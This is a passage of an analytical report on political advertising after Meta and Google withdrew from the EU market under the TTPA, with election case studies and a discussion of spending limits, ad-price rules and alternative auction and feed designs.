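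Changes in turnout alone are not enough for a candidate who starts well behind. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, of whom 3,000 lean towards the challenger, 5,000 lean towards the incumbent and 2,000 are undecided. Even if all the challenger's supporters vote and only 70% of the incumbent's do, she loses by 3,000 to 3,500 unless she wins over some of the undecided.

In a town this small, the candidate can afford to reach the 2,000 undecided voters. Showing each of them an ad ten times takes 20,000 impressions, which cost $400 even at a CPM of $20. Her main difficulty is finding out who they are, and she can avoid that by paying to reach all 10,000 voters, so that the algorithm can't leave anyone out. Ten impressions for each voter cost $2,000 at the same CPM. In a state with a million undecided voters, reaching only them ten times costs $200,000, and reaching everyone costs far more. Small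 budgets therefore confine campaigns to their own side mainly in large electorates.

The challenger's potential gain is also uncertain. Among undecided voters in the 2020 experiment, removing ads changed the margin between Trump and Biden by −0.2 points, but the confidence interval extends about 5 points in each direction. The result is therefore consistent with an effect large enough to decide most close elections.

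## What happened when Meta and Google stopped political ads in the EU

Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU in autumn 2025. The effects on the elections held since then are much harder to measure than the effects in the 2020 experiment, because there is no comparable group of voters who kept seeing the ads. The experiment had a control group of users who did.

### What the TTPA requires

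Both companies blamed the TTPA, which applies to posters and radio spots as well as online ads. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the law's definition of political advertising covers messages by or for parties, candidates and office-holders. It also covers any other message "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a legislative process, even a local one, so an environmental group's ad for a town bylaw against wood stoves could count.

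Publishers must label each political ad with its sponsor and attach a notice that gives the cost, the source of the money, any related election and whether the ad was targeted. They must keep records for seven years and share them on request with journalists, researchers and rival politicians. In the three months before a vote, they may not sell political ads to sponsors from outside the EU, except foreign residents who are eligible to take part in that vote.

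The limits on targeting also apply to delivery. A platform may use personal data to choose who sees a political ad only if it collected the data directly from the user and the user gave separate, explicit consent for political advertising. It may not use sensitive data, such as political opinions, to profile people, or use the data of anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age. If a fifth of users consented, a candidate in a ward of 7,500 voters could show personalised ads to only 1,500 of them.

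These rules are hard to apply to an ad auction that depends on predicting each user's response. A user who often clicks on posts by the Greens will probably get a high estimated action rate for a Green ad, even if nobody has recorded that user's politics. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, written in summer 2025, argues that Meta could not guarantee that its system kept sensitive data out of these predictions.

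Member states set the penalties, which can reach 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would be nearly $10 billion. By comparison, political advertisers spent only about €14 million before the 2025 German federal election. Who Targets Me thought a huge fine politically unlikely, but even a small chance of one could outweigh the revenue from political ads.

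### Why Meta and Google left

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, citing the broad definition of political advertising, the lack of reliable data on local elections in 27 countries, and the risk that technical guidance would come too late. The last concern proved fair, as the European Commission adopted the template for labels in July 2025 and published its guidelines on 8 October, two days before the rules applied.

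Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) objects mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery. Meta says it would have had to build a product that worked for neither advertisers nor users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it. It had weaker grounds than Google to object to the definition of political advertising, because it had been identifying ads about elections and social issues since 2018. Bressanelli and Bernardi also cite doubts that companies such as Google lacked the resources to identify political ads.

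Google stopped political ads in the EU on 22 September 2025 and Meta on 6 October. Meta's ban also covers ads about health, immigration, the environment and other social issues, so it affects charities as well as parties. Politicians can still post for free on both companies' platforms. TikTok had not accepted political ads since 2019.

### The European ad repository

The TTPA was supposed to replace the companies' own archives with a public EU repository of online political ads, but the repository is running only as a pilot. The Commission adopted the technical rules in April 2026 and opened the pilot on 12 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), use is voluntary, publishers will have to submit their ads only after the official launch, and the Commission had set no launch date when the pilot opened.

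In the first year of the new rules, outsiders had to rely on parties' own disclosures, the platforms' general ad libraries, and the work of local researchers. The evidence on each election depends on which of these sources was available.

### The Netherlands, October 2025

The Dutch voted about three weeks after Meta's ban began. Advertisers could publish the details required by the TTPA on politiekereclame.nl, a website launched by media industry associations. Votta tracked 65 campaigns there for AlgoSoc and found that only 43 named the media they had used. The three largest of the other 22 had spent over €3.2 million in total, including €2.4 million by the liberal party D66, the likely winner of the election. The disclosures show that parties still had plenty to spend, but not where most of the largest budgets went.

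Votta found only early reports of ads evading the ban, and no count of them. A far-right meme page that used AI to make racist images drew more engagement than any other political page on Facebook, until journalists discovered that two members of parliament ran it and the scandal forced its owners to delete it. Its success fits the worry that feeds without ads favour provocative posts, although the likely election winner came from the opposite side of politics.

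### Hungary, April 2026

Hungary was the most important test because one side had dominated the ad market. In the first nine months of 2025, the government, the governing party Fidesz and their allies paid for 87% of the HUF 4.1 billion (€10.6 million) spent on Google and Meta ads, according to Krekó and Molnár's *The Houdini Ads*. In the election on 12 April 2026, Fidesz faced Péter Magyar's party, TISZA.

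Most large political advertisers disappeared from the ad libraries that autumn, but Hungarian pro-government groups kept finding ways around the ban. One group, the National Resistance Movement, made an AI cartoon in which a fox warns the animals along the Tisza river about a property tax. Hungarians would have recognised Tisza as the name of the opposition party, but Meta's filter did not detect the reference. Another of the group's videos showed the party's leader, Péter Magyar, in a straitjacket.

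Between 10 October and 15 February, the group ran 94 ads for nine such videos. Meta labelled 89 of the ads as political, but only after the group had spent at least HUF 56 million (about €148,000) on them. The four most popular videos got 28, 17, 10 and 10 million views, while comparable videos without ads got between 14,000 and 57,000. The group may have promoted the videos it thought most likely to succeed, but that can hardly explain a more than 170-fold gap. If all the money had gone to those four videos, a thousand views would have cost about €2.30.

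Candidates also advertised. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by the civil liberties group Liberties, reports that three new Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle or regional news pages promoted the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, with 1,257 ads. Meta classed 45 of these as political. The brief also covers ads from the pages of 407 politicians and organisations between 1 January and 11 February. Pages affiliated with Fidesz ran 456 ads, a smaller opposition party ran one, and TISZA ran none.

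Meta had classed 31% of the Fidesz ads as political by 13 February and 71% three days later, when many would already have run. The wording of Meta's policy may be part of the problem. The English version bans any ad by or about a candidate. Liberties' 2026 brief notes that the Hungarian version can be read as covering only ads intended to influence an election, which would exempt a minister's video about a new road.

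Removing ads one at a time also failed to stop advertisers from running them again. In the last 50 days of the campaign, a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found that Meta classed all of them as political and took down individual ads, usually within a day. In 96% of the observed cases, the page relaunched the same video the day the previous ad ended or the day after. Google removed none of the 15 ads that researchers reported to it.

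Hungary had no authority to pursue advertisers. Asked in a freedom of information request about its enforcement of the TTPA, the Ministry of Justice said it "does not process data" on the matter.

#### Influencers and meme pages

Some of the effort to reach voters moved from ads to people who already had followers. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025) reports that in August 2025, before the ban, someone offered the owners of about 50 Hungarian meme accounts up to HUF 4 million (about €10,000) per account. These accounts typically had 30,000 to 60,000 followers, so the top offer was worth 17 to 33 cents per follower. Several owners suspected that the buyer wanted to turn the accounts into pro-government channels, but nobody has shown who was behind the offers.

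In December, pro-government influencers flew free with Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to a European Council meeting and published many posts that matched the government's messages. Such posts may count as political advertising, because the Commission's guidelines treat benefits in kind, such as travel and access to events, as payment. But according to Liberties, influencers would not have to enter the posts in the EU's public repository of political ads, because they qualify as small enterprises.

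Fidesz lost the election after 16 years in power. Journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz argue that the ban on political ads helped overall by disrupting the party's propaganda (University of Technology Sydney, 2026).

### Cyprus, May 2026

*EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes a search of the Meta, Google and TikTok ad libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates in the Cypriot parliamentary election of 24 May 2026. The search found 2,457 political ads on Meta and 887 on TikTok, where all 15 registered parties appeared. On Google it found one violating advertiser, with 15 ads. These are minimum counts because the search would have missed ads that named no party or candidate.

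Many of the ads came from candidates' official accounts. Meta asked buyers whether their ad was political but did not check whether they were standing for election, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Google verified advertisers' identities, and the researchers attribute its better result to this. That explanation fits Cyprus better than Hungary, where Google ignored the reports it received.

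Meta removed less than 1% of the Cypriot ads while they were running. After the researchers met the company, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours, compared with a previous record of about four a day. Most of these notices must have been for ads that had already finished, so they corrected the record but did little to limit how many people saw the ads. TikTok removed one ad in the first 220 days and 631 in the five days after it met the researchers.

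In September, *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Irish politicians were still advertising on Meta, and that Meta rejected the ads when someone pointed them out.

The Cypriot figures cover the number of ads, not spending or votes, so they do not show which party benefited. The researchers also found five anonymous campaigns that spread falsehoods about candidates and polling just before the vote. People could still pay to reach voters in Cyprus, but mainly if they were willing to break the platforms' rules.

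### Saxony-Anhalt, September 2026

The ban worked much better in Saxony-Anhalt's state election. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) puts the parties' effective online ad spending at zero. A few hundred ads mentioning the AfD, CDU or SPD still ran, but they reached few people, and hardly any came from official campaigns.

Parties moved most of the money they had spent on Meta and Google ads to older kinds of advertising. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, the political consultant Martin Fuchs says one German state had 40,000 more posters than at the previous election, only partly because new parties were standing. Campaigners there and in two other German states also reported larger budgets for events and more advertising in cinemas and regional newspapers. They missed being able to reach people in a single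 constituency. The article may overstate how well parties adapted, because it relies on their own accounts and its author did not ask the AfD.

The TTPA also revealed some of this spending, because it covers print. According to *Transparenz, die man suchen muss* (Dachwitz, 2026), the Greens disclosed €200,000 for agencies, €130,000 for media and €115,000 for materials. The FDP spent nearly €275,000 on posters and the BSW about €173,000. The SPD's list even included a single large poster in Gerbstedt for €229.90. The Left paid €3,000 to online creators, including the influencer Laura Gumo. Some of this information was hard to find, and the Left completed its list only after the journalist asked about the gaps.

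Two days before the vote, the AfD was polling above 40% and hoping for an absolute majority.

### Did the ban help the AfD?

Who Targets Me argues that the AfD benefited because its rivals lost access to political ads, which the AfD had hardly used. Before the 2025 federal election, the party accounted for 2.75% of German political ad spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the CDU and SPD about five times as much each. All parties could still post for free, which was an advantage for the AfD because feeds tend to promote emotional content.

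Rothut and Naderer had predicted something similar in *No Ads, New Risks*, and also expected influencers to become more important. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, adds that the AfD gains a second time when rivals copy its style. In his example, far-right accounts created a scandal over an afternoon reserved for children of colour at a Berlin swimming pool, and the CDU took up the issue and got enormous reach. He expects the AfD to benefit in the end because it set the agenda.

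By a rough calculation, the effect on votes is probably small. The calculation applies the shares above to the €14 million total and assumes the 2021 German price of about €10 per thousand impressions. It uses two of the vote rates from the previous section: 0.9 net votes per thousand impressions, which is typical of the randomised trials, and 2.5, which comes from the German regression and is probably too high.

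| Party | Approximate spending | Impressions | Votes at the lower rate | Votes at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | €3.9 million | 385 million | 350,000 | 960,000 |
| CDU | €1.9 million | 190 million | 170,000 | 480,000 |
| SPD | €1.9 million | 190 million | 170,000 | 480,000 |
| AfD | €0.4 million | 39 million | 35,000 | 96,000 |

Germans cast nearly 50 million votes in that election, so without any ads the Greens would have lost between 0.7% and 1.9% of the national vote, and the CDU and SPD at most 1% each. A loss of that size could push a small party below the 5% it needs to enter parliament, but it cannot explain AfD support above 40%. The AfD had already won about 37% in Saxony-Anhalt in February 2025, when its rivals could still buy ads. It had also built much of its audience on TikTok, where no party could officially advertise even before October 2025.

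The ban may still have had a small effect on the election. Who Targets Me claims that the disappearance of ads probably helped shape the result but did not decide it. Its argument is stronger on reach than on votes, because the rivals clearly lost a way to buy visibility.

### Did the ban limit the richest side?

Hungary appears to show the opposite, because there the ban hit a dominant governing party. At their 2025 pace, the government and its allies would have spent about HUF 1.7 billion on Google and Meta ads between 10 October and 15 February. The National Resistance Movement is known to have spent HUF 56 million, about 3% of that. The true share is higher, because other groups also advertised and platforms publish no spending for ads they do not class as political. But Fidesz seems to have lost most of the advantage it had bought openly.

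Political ads in Hungary became even more one-sided after the ban. The government side had already paid for 87% of them beforehand, and Fidesz pages ran all but one of the 457 ads counted in early 2026. A badly enforced ban reduces the number of political ads, but the remaining ones come from advertisers who break the rules.

It is unclear how much the ad ban affected the Hungarian election result. TISZA already led in many polls in 2025, when Fidesz could still advertise freely, and by early 2026 its lead was more than ten points. Fidesz had also been in power for 16 years and could have lost for many other reasons. Still, the result counts against the forecast Who Targets Me made in summer 2025, when it doubted that a ban would help the Hungarian opposition and feared a repeat of Romania. It correctly predicted that political ads would keep getting through.

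The German and Hungarian readings conflict less than they seem to, because in both the ban hurts the parties that had relied most on ads. These were the centre parties and the Greens in Germany, and the governing party in Hungary. Votta's spending data suggest that the German pattern is more common in the EU, since centre parties were the main buyers in most of the countries he studied. Whether a ban makes elections fairer therefore depends on who had been buying the ads and on what the other parties can do without ads.

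### What study would decide it

The withdrawal, which Liberties called a rare natural experiment, has no control group because the ban began almost everywhere in the EU at once. In each country, new candidates, issues and governments changed the contest at the same time. The companies also removed much of the evidence. Google closed its archive of political ads and, according to Liberties, moved 60% to 70% of the previous year's ads by major Hungarian parties into categories such as "Home & Garden". It also deletes ads it has stopped for breaking the rules, so researchers have to record them while they are running.

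The best available way to test whether political ads affect party support would be to compare parties by how much they relied on ads before October 2025. If ads increase support, EU parties that advertised heavily should have lost more of it than those that advertised little, and the same gap should not have opened in countries where the ads continued, such as the United Kingdom. Meta's records from before then are good enough to measure that reliance for many parties.

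Such a study would need far more data than national results can provide. Suppose a party's vote share typically changes by about five points between elections, and researchers compare 50 heavy advertisers with 50 light ones. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of one point, so the study could reliably detect only an effect of nearly three points or more. The German calculation suggests that the real effect is smaller.

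Comparing constituencies would work better. Data on 1,785 German candidates from 2021 already show who advertised and how much. After the next federal election, researchers could check whether candidates who had relied on ads lost support compared with others from the same party. They would also need to know what voters saw instead, for example from volunteers who share recordings of their feeds, as some participants in the 2023 X experiment did.

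Meta could settle the question faster by restoring political ads for a random group of EU users, but it would then have to comply with the TTPA. No study using any of these designs appears to have been published.

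## Laws and design changes meant to limit the advantage

A law on transparency and targeting had the side effect of ending political ads on Google and Meta in the EU. Other measures are meant to limit the advantage directly. Spending limits and public funding are meant to give campaigns equal means, while price rules and changes to the ad auction are meant to let them buy ads at an equal price. Rules on how platforms rank posts and report on their systems are meant to expose voters to a broad range of messages.

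### Spending limits in the UK

UK law sets separate spending limits for candidates and national parties. According to Erskine May's *Election campaigns*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, a candidate in an urban seat may spend £11,390 plus 8p for every registered voter, or about £17,000 in a seat the size of Holborn and St Pancras. In a by-election, the limit is £180,050. A party may spend £54,010 for each constituency it contests, or £34.1 million if it contests every seat in Great Britain.

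A candidate who spent the whole £17,000 on ads at £8 per thousand impressions would get 2.1 million impressions, or 30 per voter. At the by-election limit, she would get 320 per voter. All the campaigns in Holborn and St Pancras together spent about £215,000 online, only a fifth more than the by-election limit for a single candidate, so that limit can hardly have constrained any of them.

The national spending limit matters mainly to the largest parties. In 2024 Labour spent 88% of the maximum and the Conservatives 67%, while Reform and the Liberal Democrats each spent about 16%. If the limit had been £19.5 million, as it was until 2023, Labour would have spent 3.6 times as much as Reform instead of 5.6 times. The limit would have to fall to about £5.4 million to make all four parties' spending equal.

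Parties can also concentrate national money where a race is close. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Regulating Election Finance*, a review by the body that advises the prime minister on ethics, reports concern that digital campaigning has made this easier for large parties. If a party spent half of its £34.1 million national limit in 50 marginal seats, each would get about £340,000, 20 times what the local candidate may spend. A cap on national spending in each seat would restrict this, but platforms would have to report spending by constituency.

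Another weakness is that the national limit covers only the run-up to an election. For the July 2024 election, the period began on 6 July 2023, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Electoral Reform Society's *New donation figures make the case for capping political donations* (2026) reports that two donors gave £72 million of the £81.6 million that UK parties received in the third quarter of 2026. Those two donors gave more than twice the national limit. Before the limit applies, a party can spend such money on ads that win followers, who will still see its unpaid posts during the limited period. Spotlight on Corruption's *Spending limits explainer* (2026) therefore calls for lower limits that apply every year.

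In August 2026 two cabinet ministers asked the Electoral Commission, the UK's election regulator, to recommend changes by July 2027. In their *Letter to the Electoral Commission*, Rayner and Haigh (2026) call the spending limits for parties and candidates too high and put spending at the 2024 election at £94 million. They attribute the whole sum to parties, but the four parties above spent a total of only £64 million, so the figure probably includes spending by candidates and other campaigners. An earlier request, described in the UK government's *Political party spending limits* (2026), had left candidates out of the review.

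The Commission will have to decide what a limit should measure. The 2023 increase made up for years of inflation, but Who Targets Me considers inflation the wrong measure because campaign costs have risen more slowly. Printing costs have risen by about 37% since 2006, compared with 73% for prices in general, and volunteers are still unpaid. Who Targets Me wants the review to start from the current cost of reaching a voter. A limit in pounds becomes looser whenever ads get cheaper. If the price of a thousand impressions (CPM) fell from £8 to £5, the same £17,000 would buy 48 impressions per voter instead of 30. Malaysia's election commission is also reviewing its RM200,000 limit for parliamentary candidates and considering the cost of social media ads, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EC looking into new spending cap for election hopefuls* (2026).

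### Do limits protect the people who set them?

Incumbents write the spending limits and have less need to introduce themselves to voters, so a low limit could keep challengers unknown. In the German regression, about 620,000 extra impressions offset an incumbent's advantage. At £8 per thousand impressions, these would cost roughly £5,000, less than a third of the UK's £17,000 limit. If the German estimate is right, the UK could lower its limit considerably and still leave challengers room to catch up.

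Spending limits may also change who stands for election. Spotlight on Corruption's *Why we need stronger spending rules for political parties at elections* cites research in which a 25% cut in the limit led to candidates who were 40% less wealthy on average. This does not show that newcomers win more often.

The stronger reform would stop ministers from changing spending limits on their own. The Conservative government raised the limits in 2023 although the Electoral Commission had seen no evidence to support the change. Labour, then in opposition, spent £7 million more than the Conservatives at the next election, so the government gained little from the change. Spotlight on Corruption wants to let ministers change the limits only when the Commission recommends it. The Commission would still need parties' cooperation, and in its *Response to Minister Dixon* (2026) it warned that a thorough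 review would take time.

Parliament is already rewriting other parts of campaign finance law in the Representation of the People Bill. The bill passed the House of Commons without the cap on donations that many backbenchers wanted, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*. A cap would limit money at its source. Commons Library modelling, described by Ryan (2026) in *How might a cap on donations affect political party income*, suggests that one would have cut parties' income substantially in 2023 and 2024. Kambo (2026), in *Loose ends*, counted almost 300 amendments that the government had tabled by late November, one of them five pages long. Rules this complicated are a burden for a small party whose treasurer is a volunteer.

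### Banning ads and sharing out airtime

France restricts online campaign advertising more than the UK does. Its electoral code bans campaigns from using commercial advertising in the press or audiovisual media in the six months before an election, and in 2009 its highest administrative court applied the ban to paid links in search results. Public broadcasters show official campaign films for free, and every candidate in a presidential election gets equal time. UK parties also get free broadcasts and cannot buy television or radio ads, but the UK ban does not extend to the internet.

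A ban on paid political ads removes the richer campaign's advantage in paid impressions. It doesn't cover unpaid posts in the feed, so campaigns can still pay video producers, and supporters can still promote a candidate for free. Free airtime also has to be divided somehow. Equal shares are simple when a dozen people run for president, but in a parliamentary election a movement could get more time by splitting into five parties. Shares based on past results avoid this, but they give the most time to parties that are already strong.

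### Why US courts strike down spending limits

In 1974, Congress capped what candidates could spend, including their own money, and what independent groups could spend for or against them. The Supreme Court struck down these caps two years later in *Buckley v. Valeo*, reasoning that almost every way of reaching a large audience costs money, so a cap on spending reduces the amount of political speech. It upheld limits on contributions to candidates, because large gifts can buy favours and donors can still express support with smaller ones.

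The Court also rejected equalizing speakers' means as a reason for limits. It called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech.

In June 2026 the Court went further in *NRSC v. FEC*, striking down by six votes to three the federal caps on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). The caps had been $65,300 in most House races and about $4 million in the largest Senate contests, according to AdImpact's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026).

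The Supreme Court struck down the limits on coordinated party expenditures because the government may restrict campaign finance only to prevent corruption or its appearance, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Corruption here means a contribution in exchange for an official act. In 2001 the Court had accepted a wider aim, preventing donors' "undue influence" on politicians, but it has since abandoned it. The government also argued that donors could use a party to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. The Court replied that other rules already address this, since a gift earmarked for a candidate counts as a gift to that candidate, and parties must disclose their donors. The limits on contributions and the restrictions on coordination between candidates and super PACs remain, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme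 Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*.

Supporters of spending limits have a reply, especially suited to online advertising, to the American argument that one campaign's spending adds to the debate without taking anything from anyone else. When a campaign bids more in an ad auction, it raises the price its rivals pay. In the earlier example, candidate B raised A's CPM from $8 to $9.90 without winning any impressions. His spending reduced the amount of her speech, the harm the Court wanted to prevent. The argument is limited because shops raise A's price in the same way, and nobody proposes to cap their spending. US courts appear unlikely to accept it soon.

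Public campaign funding is still legal if the amount does not depend on what rivals spend. *Buckley* allowed the government to offer presidential candidates public money if they accept a spending limit, but no major-party nominee has taken the general-election grant since John McCain in 2008, because private fundraising brings in far more. In 2011 the Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when their opponents spent more, as OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) recounts.

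Giving each candidate the same grant can narrow the gap in funding. If candidates with $10,000 and $100,000 each receive $40,000, the richer one has 2.8 times as much money instead of 10 times as much. The grant helps the poorer candidate most at the start, when she is still buying the cheapest impressions.

### The lowest rate on television

American law regulates what candidates pay for broadcast ads. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a station may not charge a candidate more than its best commercial customer pays for an ad of the same class, length and time of day. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2022) says the rule aims to protect candidates from unfairly high prices and from paying different rates than their opponents. Cable systems must follow the same limit, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) they must also offer candidates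 any discounts and extras they give to commercial advertisers.

Candidates qualify for the lowest rate on television ads, while super PACs pay the ordinary price, so a candidate's dollar buys more airtime than an outside group's. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) confirmed that party ads qualify for the lowest rate if they are coordinated with a candidate, but not if they are independent. Four Democratic candidates objected that the law reserves that rate for candidates.

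In August a federal appeals court agreed with the Democrats, but the Supreme Court suspended its ruling on 4 September. Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees* (2026) explains that the justices thought the candidates had gone to court too early, while the FCC was still considering their complaint. The justices did not decide who was right about the rate. The appeals court then gave the FCC a deadline to decide, and the Supreme Court blocked that order too, on 14 October (Roll Call's *Political ad rates case frozen through midterms* (2026)). The wider rule therefore applied until election day.

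The discounted television rate for candidates helped the richer party more once *NRSC v. FEC* removed the cap on how much parties could spend at that rate. For example, if a spot costs $500 at the candidates' rate and $1,500 at the ordinary one, one party might have $1 million for a House race and the other $200,000. Under the old cap, each could spend $65,300 at the low rate and the rest at the ordinary one, which bought about 750 spots for the first party and 220 for the second. With no cap, both pay the low rate for every spot and can buy 2,000 and 400, so the richer party goes from 3.4 times as many spots as the other to 5 times as many.

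Republicans told their supporters that unlimited spending at the low rate would help their party more because its committees had raised more money. According to ABC News' *What the Supreme Court's decision on campaign spending means for the midterms* (2026), the Republican National Committee had more than $125 million in reserve that summer, while the Democratic National Committee had less than $15 million and owed more than $18 million.

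### Could the lowest rate work online?

Online ads have no equivalent of the rule that entitles candidates to a television station's lowest commercial rate. A television station has a price for thirty seconds during the evening news, so an official can compare what two candidates paid, but an online ad auction sets a new price for every impression. To copy the rule, a regulator would have to define comparable impressions, such as those shown to adults in one city in one week, and make the platform refund any candidate who paid more per thousand impressions than the cheapest commercial advertiser. The comparison would be rough, because the cheapest advertiser might be selling something only pensioners want.

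Broadcasters complain that the lowest rate costs them money, and according to an FCC statement criticising the March notice, a wider rule will reduce advertising income that stations need. Platforms could make the same complaint, but with less justification. Political advertisers spent about €14 million before Germany's 2025 election, so half-price ads would have cost the platforms only about €7 million, a small sum for companies of their size.

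A stronger objection to a price rule for platforms is the cost of building and checking a separate system. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU because the market was too small to justify the trouble of following its rules. American stations cannot refuse political ads so easily, because federal law requires them to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. A price rule would need a similar duty to sell, or platforms could avoid it by refusing political ads.

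### Flat prices, separate auctions and quotas

Votta and colleagues argue that platforms should adapt ad delivery to elections, because they currently optimise it for commercial results. They do not prescribe a design, and the main options change different parts of the process.

With a flat price, the platform charges every campaign the same amount per thousand impressions. This removes gaps like the 4% average in the European test. But if the market price per thousand is €8 for young adults and €5 for older ones, a platform charging a flat €6 earns €2 less than the market price on young adults and €1 more on older ones. Unless the law requires it to show ads to both groups, it will prefer to show them to older adults. A flat price also no longer balances supply and demand, so the platform needs another way to choose between campaigns that want the same slot.

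A separate auction would reserve some ad slots for politics and let campaigns bid only against each other. Shops that want young customers would then no longer raise the price of reaching young voters. The auction would also have to ignore the estimated action rate, which is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to respond to an ad. Otherwise, it would still favour ads that match a user's politics. Rich campaigns could still outbid poor ones.

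The reserved slots would limit the total volume of political ads. Suppose each of 70,000 voters sees 50 ads a day and the platform reserves 5% of those for political ads. Over 30 days, voters would see 5.25 million political ads, or 75 each, compared with the estimated 382 each in Holborn and St Pancras. Extra money would then mostly raise the price of the reserved slots.

A quota guarantees each campaign a share of impressions. British law already does something similar by letting every parliamentary candidate send voters one piece of mail with free delivery. An online version might give each candidate ten impressions per voter. In a seat of 70,000 voters, at £8 per thousand impressions, that would cost £5,600 per candidate, or £56,000 if ten people stood. It would help unknown candidates most, because the first ads voters see from a candidate do the most to make that candidate familiar.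 The state or the platform would have to pay, and a free allotment might attract people who stand only for the publicity. Free mail has the same drawback, which the UK reduces by requiring a deposit from every candidate.

### What random delivery would do

Under random delivery, the candidate still chooses an audience, but the platform picks at random which people in it see the ad. To do this, the platform would have to pick a user first and then pay whatever it takes to win that person's next impression. Removing predictions from the auction score would not be enough, because a campaign with a low bid would still win only the users whom no commercial advertiser wanted to reach, and these are not a random sample.

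In the earlier example of a small city, suppose that 8 million impressions are available, 2 million each at CPMs of $5, $10, $20 and $40. The present system starts with the cheapest impressions, while a random draw would have an average CPM of $18.75.

| Delivery | $10,000 campaign | $100,000 campaign | Richer campaign's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest impressions first | 2.0 million | 6.75 million | 3.4 times |
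| Random | 0.53 million | 5.3 million | 10 times |

Under random delivery, the small campaign loses 73% of its impressions and the large one only 21%, because random delivery removes low-priced impressions, the only kind the small campaign buys.

A random draw also changes who sees a campaign's ads. Suppose that 30% of the audience support the candidate, 20% are undecided and the rest support her rival. In the extreme case where the cheapest impressions all belong to her supporters, she gets 2 million impressions among supporters and none among undecided voters without the draw. With it, she gets 160,000 among supporters and 107,000 among undecided voters. If she wants donations, the draw is much worse for her, since the cost per thousand supporter impressions rises from $5 to $62.50. If she wants to persuade people, the draw lets her reach some undecided voters, at about $94 per thousand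 impressions. Half of her impressions go to her rival's supporters, who might also become more likely to vote.

If platforms had to deliver political ads at random within the audience a campaign chose, it could still avoid reaching many uninterested people by uploading a list of likely supporters. Random delivery within that list would change little. Parties with good voter data would gain an advantage over newcomers, who now depend on the platform to find interested people. The rule would therefore also need limits on targeting, such as Google's restriction to location, age and gender.

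A regulator could protect small campaigns by combining random delivery with a subsidised flat price. At $5 per thousand impressions, the $10,000 campaign would get its 2 million impressions back, spread across a cross-section of the city. But the $100,000 campaign could then pay for 20 million impressions when only 8 million exist, so the regulator would also have to cap each campaign's share. The platform would forgo $13.75 on every thousand impressions. Random delivery makes more sense with the flat price and the cap than alone.

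One practical merit of a random draw is that outsiders could check it. If half of the target audience are women and an ad reaches 10,000 people, the draw should produce between 49% and 51% women about 95 times in 100. If the advertisers had asked for everyone, the 71% male audience of far-right ads in Sweden would stand out at once. The calculation would have to allow for people who rarely open the app, because they are less likely to be shown any ad.

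The TTPA's consent rule pushes ad delivery in a similar direction. With Meta and Google out of the market, nobody knows how an auction would work under the rule at large scale.

### What the EU requires of feeds

The DSA applies to organic posts as well as ads. Its strictest duties cover platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Democracy Reporting International lists the duties that affect ranking. Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommender systems and let users change the settings, and the largest must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. If a platform demotes a post as a moderation measure, it must tell the author why. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to elections and public debate, and give researchers access to data.

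None of these duties requires political balance. The Commission's election guidelines recommend that platforms consider "media diversity and pluralism" when they design recommendations, but they do not recommend giving each party an equal share. Lawmakers writing a stricter rule would first have to choose a baseline for balance. In the German TikTok tests, a feed that matched the supply of videos would have shown far more AfD content than one that matched the party's share of the vote, and a feed with equal shares for each party would have differed from both. Officials would also have to decide which posts count as left or right.

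Democracy Reporting International suggests that a lasting skew towards one side could fall under the duty on risks, as a risk to elections, if it polarises or radicalises users, especially those who showed no preference. The case is stronger if coordinated manipulation caused the skew. Regulators would need evidence of the harm as well as the skew. Evidence of harm is hard to get, and the 2023 X experiment is one of very few to link a feed to political opinions. The platforms' first risk assessments contained little about recommender systems and even less about what the platforms had done to reduce the risks.

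The feed without profiling is easier to enforce but helps less than it appears to. Users have to choose it, and it cannot undo the effect of past recommendations on whom they follow. It may still broaden what users see, because the chronological feed in the X experiment contained a much larger share of posts from news organisations than the ranked one.

Another design, called bridging-based ranking, favours posts that appeal to people on different sides. A post about bus fares liked by 40% of left-wing readers and 40% of right-wing readers would rank above a slogan liked by 80% of one side and nobody on the other. Buying engagement from one party's supporters would therefore do less to raise a post's rank. The design would also push down posts from a new party whose ideas most people still reject, which is a serious drawback in an election.

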